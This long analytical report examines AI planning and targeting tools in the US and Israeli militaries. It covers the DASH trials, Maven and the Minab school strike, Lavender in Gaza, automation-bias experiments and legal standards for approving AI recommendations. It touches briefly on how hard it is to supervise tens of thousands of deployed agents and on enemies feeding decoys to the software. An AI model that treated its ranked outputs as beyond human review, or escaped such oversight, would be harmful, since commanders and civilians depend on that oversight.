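| DASH 2 | People: 3 plans in about 16 minutes. Tools: 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially about equal, though some machine plans would not have worked |
| DASH 3 | People: about 19 minutes. Tools: under a minute | People: 48% workable. Best tool: 97% |

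In DASH 2 the companies had two weeks to write their software. Major General Robert Claude said the software's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. An officer needs more expertise to notice such a mistake than to reject an absurd plan. But some errors were easy to fix. The Air Force said that changing one algorithm would have raised a tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

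DASH 3 took place in September 2025 at an unclassified site in downtown Las Vegas run by a squadron from Nellis Air Force Base. Six companies and a team from the squadron brought tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) describes the problems they had to solve. Some were standard, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft whose base was damaged. Others were unusual, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

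The evaluators rated each plan on whether it was "viable and tactically valid". Henley does not define the phrase, name the evaluators, or say how many plans and human planners there were. In War on the Rocks, the analysts Richards and Arrington take the phrase to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. On that reading, a plan for the wrong objective could still count as viable.

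The comparison also favoured the software because it set the best of seven tools, at 97 per cent, against the typical human result of 48 per cent. Comparing the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, would have been fairer. The people were working outside their usual field. Most knew air operations but not the other kinds, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers deliberately put them under time pressure.

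Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile statistics. The company behind the best tool had reworked all of them for its software, standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written passages, according to Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project. The "under a minute" figure doesn't include the time for this work. The simulation also handled weather poorly, so human controllers had to announce effects such as a closed airfield.

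The result is impressive even with these advantages. People under pressure forgot or misremembered what they had read, whereas Ohlund said "the computer does not forget". Real crises also bring unfamiliar problems and too many documents. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who had been sceptical, called some of the machine plans "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use. In his team's model of planning, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps. The briefing papers already included the commander's intent, so a person had set the priorities before the software started.

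### Language models at US Forces Japan

Denzel and his fellow planners at U.S. Forces Japan used language models on a problem where the commander's aims were in dispute. The headquarters has to keep forces ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy. These jobs come from different authorities, and each has its own measure of success. The planners worked mostly on classified networks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet inside the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for combining intelligence and planning operations. They also experimented with Ask Sage, a service that offered models from several companies.

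The planners asked the models to set out the command's roles, missions and functions in a single framework. According to Denzel, each version was tidy and easy to defend, but each failed at a different point, usually because it put one role above the others. Writing a new version took so little effort that the planners could produce several and compare where they failed. They concluded that no single framework would fit and advised the commander to accept three separate roles, each with its own missions. The commander set the priorities within each role.

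This was a sensible use of a language model, because the planners used its output to find disagreements instead of just adopting the best-looking version. However, keeping three roles side by side postpones the choice that Denzel demands of commanders. If two roles need the same officers or aircraft in the same week, someone will still have to rank those roles.

Denzel has also seen staffs treat a coherent machine recommendation as a decision. He wants them to show the commander what each version proposes and where it fails. He is one planner describing his own headquarters, with no comparison group, so his account can't establish how often either kind of use occurs.

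CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that in March 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon called for the military to stop using the company's technology within six months. The planners' method should work with other companies' models too.

### War games at the Army War College

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, report on two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025. In both, the players used Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

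On 18 July, one team in a Pacific war game could use the AI tool Donovan. The instructors at first discouraged the team from using it, but once they allowed it, the players immediately asked for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players built on it for half an hour before they noticed the problem, and even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

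This mistake matters more for setting priorities than a wrong fuel figure would. A plan that assumes enough of everything contains no priorities, because it doesn't have to leave any demand unmet. The players had to set priorities half an hour late, when they had already started to believe in the plan.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, trainee Army strategists had to propose a policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation. The lead instructor noticed that nobody had considered Taiwan. Neither the scenario, the students' papers nor Donovan had mentioned it.

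Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about unprecedented situations. This example doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Tension over Taiwan has plenty of precedents, the students missed it as well, and nobody seems to have asked the model what the scenario had left out. The case does show that a tool may fail to supply an objective its users have forgotten. Wilcox and Metcalf describe their evidence as anecdotal, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. Their advice, which doesn't depend on the model, is that staff should think a problem through before they consult the software and that training should let them see it fail.

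### The triage trap and the filters in human staffs

The players in the Pacific game could find the flaw in Donovan's plan because they had the plan in front of them. Talbert's triage trap concerns plans that never reach anyone, and DASH 2 shows how the volume of machine plans could create it. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to read the plans for a single problem. Some filter has to reduce the 300 plans to a handful, and that filter will settle many of the priorities.

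Showing several options would not necessarily help. Suppose the software in the battery case generates 300 plans and displays the three with the highest scores. If the weights favour the ridge, all three may send the artillery fire there, at slightly different times or from different positions. The commander would then see three plans with the same priority, and the best plan for the bridge might be fortieth on the list. Displaying the best plan for each battalion would let the commander choose the priority without taking any more time.

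Talbert gives an example from an exercise in which he was on the red team. AI software was searching hotel security footage for a role-player from the other side. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise. He no longer resembled what the software had been trained to detect, so it ranked that camera lower and others higher. After data from another sensor suggested that he had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. Nothing had malfunctioned, and the analyst could correct the error only because the footage still existed and there was time to review it.

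Human staffs filter options too. The planners in DASH 2 offered three plans and presumably dismissed others without writing them down. In 2023 an Israeli officer withheld or softened a subordinate's warning about Hamas before it reached the head of military intelligence. Talbert accepts that the failure is not new and says that AI speeds up existing pressures. A tool that examines 300 plans may also find a good one that a few tired officers would have missed.

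This reply refutes any claim that commanders used to see every option, but human staffs and software still differ. A commander can ask a staff officer what she rejected and why, and her career may suffer if she hid something important. Different staffs also omit different options, while a program used by many headquarters can omit the same one in all of them. The Maven Smart System alone had more than 50,000 users by May 2026. But software can store every plan it rejects and the score that ruled it out, which no human staff does. Whether the trap is worse with machines therefore depends largely on whether the designers kept that record and whether commanders have time to consult it.

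Talbert proposes several safeguards:

- Doctrine should say when a system must show alternatives or its uncertainty, even if that takes longer.
- Where manpower allows, the person who finds a target with AI should not be the one who authorises the strike.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment.
- Whoever authorises a strike should first explain the reason in one sentence.

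Only the first of these deals directly with options that nobody sees. The others make people think harder about what is already on the screen. He admits that units under pressure may turn any of them into a ritual.

The Brazilian paper *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which AI ranks targets or tasks by criteria that the command has set beforehand, and a human must approve any recommendation before it affects weapons or operations. It also proposes measuring how often people overrule the system and how long they take to approve its recommendations. If officers approved everything within seconds, that would suggest they were not really choosing, although it would also happen if the recommendations were very good.

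### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which could bring such filtering to several of its largest commands. The project uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. The Department of War's press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) The Pentagon's chief AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and the main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the agents will recommend courses of action, and the first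 uses will include predictive targeting.

According to the press release, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders stay in charge of every decision. Even if that is true, much of the priority-setting may happen before the commander decides. When agents scan thousands of reports and produce a few options, their output determines which developments get the commander's attention. The press release doesn't explain how the agents rank what they find, or whether a commander can see what they left out.

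Supervising the agents may also be difficult. Stanley, head of the AI office, told Congress in May that the Pentagon's general AI platform had already deployed more than 60,000 agents (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Most of these do office work and are separate from Agent Network. An intelligence security official who does not work on the project told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

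Defense One also quotes Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP, who argues that language models must fail at tasks that need more computation than they can perform. This objection is weaker than it sounds for agents, because they can hand hard calculations to ordinary programs. Braga and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that in tests agents become much less reliable on long tasks because they plan badly, lose track of earlier information and build on their own errors.

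Stanley also mentioned a decision tool for the Pacific command that deals with "sustainment and risk", where sustainment means keeping forces supplied with fuel, ammunition and repairs. Those supplies would be short in a war across the Pacific, so a tool of this kind could influence which units can fight. He did not explain in his statement how it ranks the units' needs.

### The proposal for a smaller staff

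Richards and Arrington argue in War on the Rocks that armed forces should use tools like these to redesign the headquarters itself. They would use AI to shrink the part of a staff that produces information, but leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it. They think that adding an AI assistant to every section without changing the organisation would waste the opportunity. They want the Pentagon to test the redesign in one headquarters first.

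They would start with the running estimate, a staff section's continually updated judgment of the situation. Officers spend many hours collecting data for these estimates and assembling briefings, but commanders often leave without the knowledge they need to decide. If software collected the data, a smaller group of experienced officers could concentrate on challenging the results. A smaller headquarters also emits fewer electronic signals and can move and disperse more easily, which makes it harder for drones and long-range missiles to find.

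Richards and Arrington warn that officers may trust polished work that they did not produce and cannot easily check. They add that a staff that stops planning by hand may be unable to do it when the network fails. An enemy could also feed the software decoys and false signals, which a headquarters with few analysts might process quickly without detecting the deception. They note that Chinese procurement documents present similar tools partly as a remedy for weaknesses in China's officer corps, and advise the United States not to rely on the tools for that purpose.

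Producing information is harder to separate from answering for it than their division implies. The major who writes an intelligence estimate decides which reports to leave out and can explain why afterwards. If software writes the estimate, the officer who presents it must answer for omissions he did not make and may not know about. A trial of the smaller staff should therefore test both how quickly its officers produce a plan and whether they can find out what the software left out.

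The proposal might also weaken the expertise it depends on. Many officers presumably learn to spot a bad estimate by writing their own and making mistakes. If junior officers no longer write estimates, the armed forces will need another way to train the senior officers who are supposed to challenge the machine's.

### What the tools could do by late 2026

By the end of 2026, language models could summarise orders and intelligence, draft plans and produce competing versions of a campaign within minutes. American staffs were using them for real work as well as in trials. Specialised tools could combine routes, fuel, timing and weapons into a workable plan much faster than people could, if someone had already prepared the data. There was much less evidence that these tools worked well when reports were incomplete, when the enemy used deception or when a plan involved a long chain of decisions.

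Companies claimed more than they had shown in public. The Thunderforge project is developing planning agents for the American commands in the Pacific and Europe. Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a January post for Scale AI, that these agents "will be designed" to run thousands of simulations overnight, which describes an aim rather than a finished product. In a later advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI credits its agents with cutting planning time by 36 per cent. The figure is believable, but it comes from a company trying to sell the product. The gain is much smaller than in the Air Force trials, perhaps because drafting options is only a small part of planning.

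Armies were still experimenting with AI planning tools. On 20 October the US Army reported that its III Armored Corps had tested such tools with British and Polish partners, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*. The article warns that a fictional report from an exercise could lose the label marking it as fictional as it passes from one AI tool to another. A commander could then see three matching reports that all derive from the same invented event. The article does not claim that this has happened.

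In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office. The office's mission and existing programmes would stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). At the end of that month, a senior Air Force official predicted that AI would transform war games in the coming years, as Losey (2026) reported in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*.

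## AI-ranked target lists and the people who approve them

Armed forces have used AI to help choose targets in real wars, as well as to draft plans for exercises, as in the American trials. Software searches intelligence records for people or sites to attack and helps rank them, and officers approve the strikes. Israel worked this way in Gaza after October 2023, and so did the United States in its war with Iran in 2026. On the first day of that war, American missiles destroyed a primary school. Both governments say that people make the decisions, but an officer can approve a list without having set its priorities.

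### What approving a list decides

Several specialists normally work on a target before anyone attacks it. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, lists intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who plan how to attack each target), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Staff also assess how well each target fits the operation's aims. When there are too few aircraft or missiles to attack every target, the highest-ranked targets come first.

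A headquarters can run short of reviewers before it runs short of missiles. If checking a site properly takes half an hour, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, which is about three months' work for one reviewer or a little over a working week for ten. A headquarters in a hurry therefore has to decide which targets to check closely as well as which to strike. Military value is a poor guide to which targets to check, because checking helps most where the records are likely to be wrong.

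An officer who accepts or rejects each target on a list can veto any strike on it, which can save lives, but setting priorities requires more. The officer must also know why the targets are ranked as they are and which ones fell just below the cut-off, and must have the time and authority to change the ranking. A list can meet or fail these conditions whether it was made with AI or typed by a clerk.

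### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army's Gospel system (Habsora in Hebrew) recommended buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender helped identify people as suspected militants. Much of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call. His sources told him that Lavender used surveillance data to score most people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

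Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli army called his figures "baseless in fact", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion.

| | What the unnamed officers reported | What the army said |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | A list of up to 37,000 suspected militants | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
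| Time to approve a target | About 20 seconds | The systems help human analysts and do not replace them |
| Errors | About 10 per cent of those listed | The figures are wrong |

The army has therefore confirmed that Lavender exists and that analysts used it, but not how quickly they approved its results or how often it was wrong. The Cove's main point is that an army using such systems needs a written procedure for human approval, whatever the exact figures. But the figures do affect whether anyone was really choosing. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, but would have no time to compare one person with another. If 10 per cent of those names were wrong, 3,700 people would be wrongly listed. With the lower figures The Cove mentions, a list of 3,700 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the number would be 37.

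*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the early reports of approval within seconds were probably incorrect. It cites a later Washington Post investigation and attributes the way the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If so, the most important choice was the confidence threshold. A lower threshold puts more militants on the list, but also more innocent people. The commanders who set it decided how many mistakes to accept, and the officers approving targets applied that decision. Quick approvals would not be surprising under such a rule, so both accounts could be partly right.

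The Post also reported that the army ran out of the targets it had listed before the war and used AI to generate more so that it could keep up the pace of strikes. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, which relays the investigation, the army raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept for each high-level Hamas operative from one to 15. The army replied that human analysts make the final decisions and that those decisions comply with the law.

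If the Post was right, the army at that stage was short of targets, not aircraft. The order of the list would then have mattered less than the rules for getting onto it. People set those rules, deciding how strong the evidence had to be and how many bystanders a strike was allowed to kill. That partly supports Denzel, but it doesn't show that anyone weighed a particular strike against its alternatives.

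### Maven and the opening strikes on Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System, which Denzel's planners also used, combines more than 150 sources of data. Kahn and colleagues write that before 2026 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air attack on Iran. Pentagon officials had to find strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond. Central Command put the naval branch of the Revolutionary Guards high on its list. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

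American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every minute and a half. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news report relaying an article in The Atlantic, gives a total of 13,000 for the first weeks. These figures measure the pace of the strikes, not how fast officers approved them, since the staff had finalised many of the first day's targets beforehand. But the officials said the demand for such a large attack had left less time to finalise targets.

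People clearly set the broad priorities in this campaign. The administration chose an overwhelming opening attack, and Central Command chose the Guards' navy as one of the main targets. Much less is public about how Maven helped rank individual sites, or whether commanders saw the ones it ranked lower. If they didn't, they may have fallen into Talbert's triage trap.

The ranking also affected how long anyone had to check a site. With 13,000 targets to hit over several weeks, a low-ranked site could be struck later, leaving more time to find a mistake.

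### The school at Minab

On 28 February two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base, on land that had once been part of it. The school had been open since 2016 and had its own website. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

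Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered an investigation, which began in March. The Pentagon has not published the results, but unnamed officials described them to Bloomberg. Their account and other press reports suggest this sequence:

1. The main American targeting database listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which had once been correct.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this, but in a system that was not connected to the database.
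3. Central Command officers worked out the coordinates for the strike from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Middle East Eye.
4. Staff entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
5. Some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.
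6. No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site.

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds, again citing the New York Times, that the officers used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images from 2018. The officers' images may have been older than reported, or the officers may have misread them.

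The missing review followed from Defence Secretary Hegseth's earlier decision to dismantle most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm. People with direct knowledge of the cuts said that several teams had lost about 90 per cent of their staff, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten members to one. Commanders also chose not to involve the specialists in planning. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

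A United Nations fact-finding mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. It reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, it concluded that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, and had not been hit by a stray missile or in an attack on the base. The White House and the State Department dismissed the report.

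The UN Fact-Finding Mission that reported on U.S. strikes in Iran is not a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. In the Lawfare commentary *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

### Did AI play a part?

The false record that led to the strike was a human error, already years old when the war began. Nothing public shows that an AI model misidentified the school as a naval building. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data.

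The same mistake can happen without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had used outdated maps and databases to locate a Yugoslav arms agency.

AI may still have contributed to the mistake at Minab. If staff believed Maven would catch old intelligence, they had less reason to look for it themselves, and because the list took only minutes to prepare, they had fewer chances to notice it. The unnamed officials think this happened. They had read or worked on the investigation, but they may also have had an interest in spreading the blame beyond their own headquarters, and outsiders can't check their account until the Pentagon publishes the investigation. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. This shows that such a check was possible,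 but it doesn't show that anyone was justified in expecting Maven to perform it before the strike.

On this evidence, AI probably made a bad record more dangerous but did not cause it. Amnesty International UK was right to ask investigators to examine how AI might have affected the intelligence, targeting decisions and precautions, without assuming that it had.

Nobody had publicly answered for the strike by late November. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they intended to hold back the main report until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress drafted provisions to force the report's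 release. By comparison, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others within a year of the Belgrade bombing.

### Do officers defer to algorithms?

The most direct experiment on this question compared future army officers with civilians. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to take part, and 236 completed the survey. The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

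Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten test rounds of seven or ten seconds each, and part of the aircraft was often hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in training.

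The study measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The count included only the five easier rounds, in which people could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when given it, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
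| Did not follow correct AI advice, share of AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. They also rightly gave more weight to a well-tested adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often as they did for one still in training (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference.

The experiment does not show that training caused this. The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways, including how the academy had selected them, and they took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were also much better at the task. The civilians did hardly better than chance during practice, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of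 it. But knowledge and experience of AI made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that AI education protected the cadets.

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. They found similar rates in both groups, 44 and 45 per cent, and far more of it than automation bias. These rates are probably much too high as measures of distrust. The cadets' figure covers 516 rounds. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which would make about 519 rounds with advice. The figure therefore seems to include nearly every AI round, even those in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds were not rejecting the AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate distrust of the AI from confidence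 in one's first answer.

Too little trust in an automated system can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The experiment provides little evidence about the kind of error that the officials described at Minab, because the cadets could follow bad advice but had no chance to miss something the AI had failed to mention. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it did not point out, and they monitored less well than people with no aid. Later research summarised by Kahn and colleagues found more automation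 bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If that holds for target lists, a better tool will produce fewer errors, but officers will catch a smaller share of them.

Nobody in these experiments had to approve a ranked list, and no one would die if they were wrong.

### The legal standard for relying on a recommendation

Armed forces agree that a commander remains responsible for a strike that AI recommended, but they disagree on how much the commander must check first. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment" (Directive 3000.09), and the British standard is "appropriate human oversight". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". The Cove points out that the law is the same in each case. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, and a court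 would ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

Nobody has settled what a reasonable commander does with a machine's recommendation. The Cove describes an Australian officer who receives one at 2.47 a.m. from an ally's system, with a confidence score of 0.94. He has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for his legal officer. He has never met the people who compiled the intelligence and cannot fully audit the model. Even if the score is accurate, about six in every hundred such recommendations will be wrong. If the model was trained on outdated records, like those in the Minab database, the error rate could be much higher.

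The Rendulic ruling protects commanders who honestly misjudge a situation, but software can make a false situation look convincing. If honest belief were enough, a more polished display and fewer questions might give a commander a better defence. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target guards against this, but it doesn't settle whether checking the same software again counts as verification. An independent source, such as a recent photograph, would be much stronger evidence that the commander had met the duty. There might be no time to get one if the ninety seconds were necessary to stop an attack. If they came from a self-imposed schedule, as at Minab, the commander's superiors have more to explain.

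The knowledge that would make someone responsible for a strike can also be split among several people. The UN mission found that the United States attacked the school while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. One analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but the commander who approved the strike may never have seen the note. A state may therefore have broken the law even if a prosecutor could not prove that any one officer knew enough to be guilty.

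The Cove suggests procedures that units could try before the law becomes clearer. The operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and the commander would acknowledge each. Above a certain level of risk, a second officer would have to agree. The legal officer would ask whether the target was lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. This question is the most useful, because an answer that only repeats the recommendation would show that there was no other evidence. None of the procedures requires anyone to ask whether another target should come first.

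### The testimony of September 2026

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group within the US House of Representatives, discussed the subject at a hearing in September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Military Times reported. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a bad recommendation and intervene quickly enough. In many cases, she said, the person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

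Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, wanted to know whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He was less concerned with how autonomous it is. Small changes in the data can make a statistical system produce very different results, and investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it recommended a target.

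Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace warned against blaming AI for every problem. If commanders accept a certain level of civilian harm, the software works within that limit. He also asked to what extent the Pentagon was checking whether its thousands of strikes had hit their intended targets.

In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for its data system had ended and that its senior committee had stopped meeting. The law requires annual reports on civilian casualties, but they need not mention whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. Without this modest change, Congress can't tell whether strikes that involve AI go wrong more or less often than others.

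Mysyshyn's argument is sound but limited. A record of approval proves that someone accepted a recommendation, not that they could have refused it. The overruling rates and approval times that Braga and colleagues want to measure would be better evidence of control, as would a log of what the officers had looked at. But the witnesses were mostly concerned with stopping wrongful strikes. An officer could have enough time to reject every bad target and still have no say in how the remaining targets were ranked.

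### Could the same tools reduce civilian harm?

Supporters of these tools reply that AI can check far more information than a tired officer. In 2025 Palantir engineers demonstrated software that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and homes. The software always uses the No Strike List, the American military's worldwide list of certain civilian sites. Commanders choose the other data, the search distance and the number of checks. Officers can also use optional AI tools to search news reports, videos and social media for signs of civilians.

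The Minab case supports this argument more than it first appears to. The school had a website and an active social media presence, and its playground was visible from space. A search of public sources could well have found it in seconds, whereas the human system failed for seven years to connect one analyst's note to the right database. An unnamed person familiar with Maven's new function says it has already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published figures, but the claim is plausible.

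David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, thinks slow approval also has drawbacks. Planners told him that getting a target in Syria approved could take more than 45 days in 2015, partly because some strikes required complete certainty that no civilian would be harmed. But he doubts that these tools would be much use in a war with China, where there could be thousands of targets a day and the main ones would be far from civilians. The war with Iran also began with more than 1,000 targets in a day, including a school beside a naval base.

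Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian casualties, agrees that AI could help armed forces but sees a tension between its speed and the need to study who lives near a target. Whether that study gets done depends on how commanders use the time the software saves. If Maven cuts hours of work to minutes, they can check doubtful sites or strike more targets.

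AI could help with the first use by ranking targets for review. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 sites as doubtful, checking those carefully at half an hour each would take 50 hours, instead of 500 for the whole list. This could make a small team much more effective, as long as somebody also checked a random sample of the other 900. Otherwise, a school the software missed would get even less attention than before. Central Command would also need more than one person to check the sites, and the strikes would have to wait for the results.

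## Arguments for and against reserving the choice to humans

People approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran, so a rule that a human must approve every strike would have changed little in either war. A stricter rule would let only people decide which demands come first. Its supporters argue that setting priorities takes value judgments, that only a person can answer for the result, and that war is too uncertain to leave to machines. The main argument against it is that formulas often judge better than experts.

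### The argument from value

Denzel's conceptual claim supports a rule of this kind if one adds a premise about who may choose:

1. Nobody can rank competing demands without deciding how much each one counts.
2. The facts do not settle how much each one counts.
3. Only people are entitled to settle it.
4. Therefore people must set the priorities.

In the battery case, three sets of weights produced three different winners from the same facts, which supports the first two premises. Most people would probably accept the third. But the conclusion doesn't specify which people should make the choice, or when. People could write the weights into a rule years in advance and let a computer apply it.

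The United States uses a formula to set priorities for donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national organ-sharing system, gives each patient a composite allocation score and ranks the patients who could use a particular donor's lungs. According to OPTN (2021), the score includes how long a patient would probably survive on the waiting list and after a transplant, as well as biological factors such as blood type that make a match harder to find. A committee of the network proposed the formula, the public had two months to comment, and the proposal went to the board of directors in December 2021. The formula took effect in 2023.

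During the consultation, OPTN asked the public whether survival on the waiting list should count the same as survival after a transplant or twice as much. An invented example shows why the answer mattered. Each patient has one rating from 0 to 1 for urgency and another for expected survival after a transplant, and the two ratings are together worth up to 50 points.

| | Urgency | Survival after transplant | Score with equal weights | Score if urgency counts double |
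|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 27.5 | **31.7** |
| Patient B | 0.4 | 0.8 | **30.0** | 26.7 |

Even if doctors agreed on every medical fact about these two patients, the weights would still decide who got the lungs. In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, several versions of the formula cut deaths on the waiting list by between 36 and 47 per cent, with larger cuts when the waiting list counted for more. Equal weights sent more lungs to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. The network chose equal weights of 25 per cent each. The medical review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports that transplants have since increased and deaths on the waiting list have fallen, while short-term survival after surgery has not declined.

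No doctor weighs Patient A against Patient B when the lungs arrive, but people made the value judgment behind the formula, and the public can find out who they were. People also hear appeals for exceptions and correct the formula. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that lungs had gone to patients out of the ranked order more often since the formula began. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says that the board then made some changes by emergency action, before the normal process had finished. In the revised score, the two survival weights are 23.61 per cent each. If the other weights all shrank in the same proportion, the weight for efficient transport and placement rose from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent.

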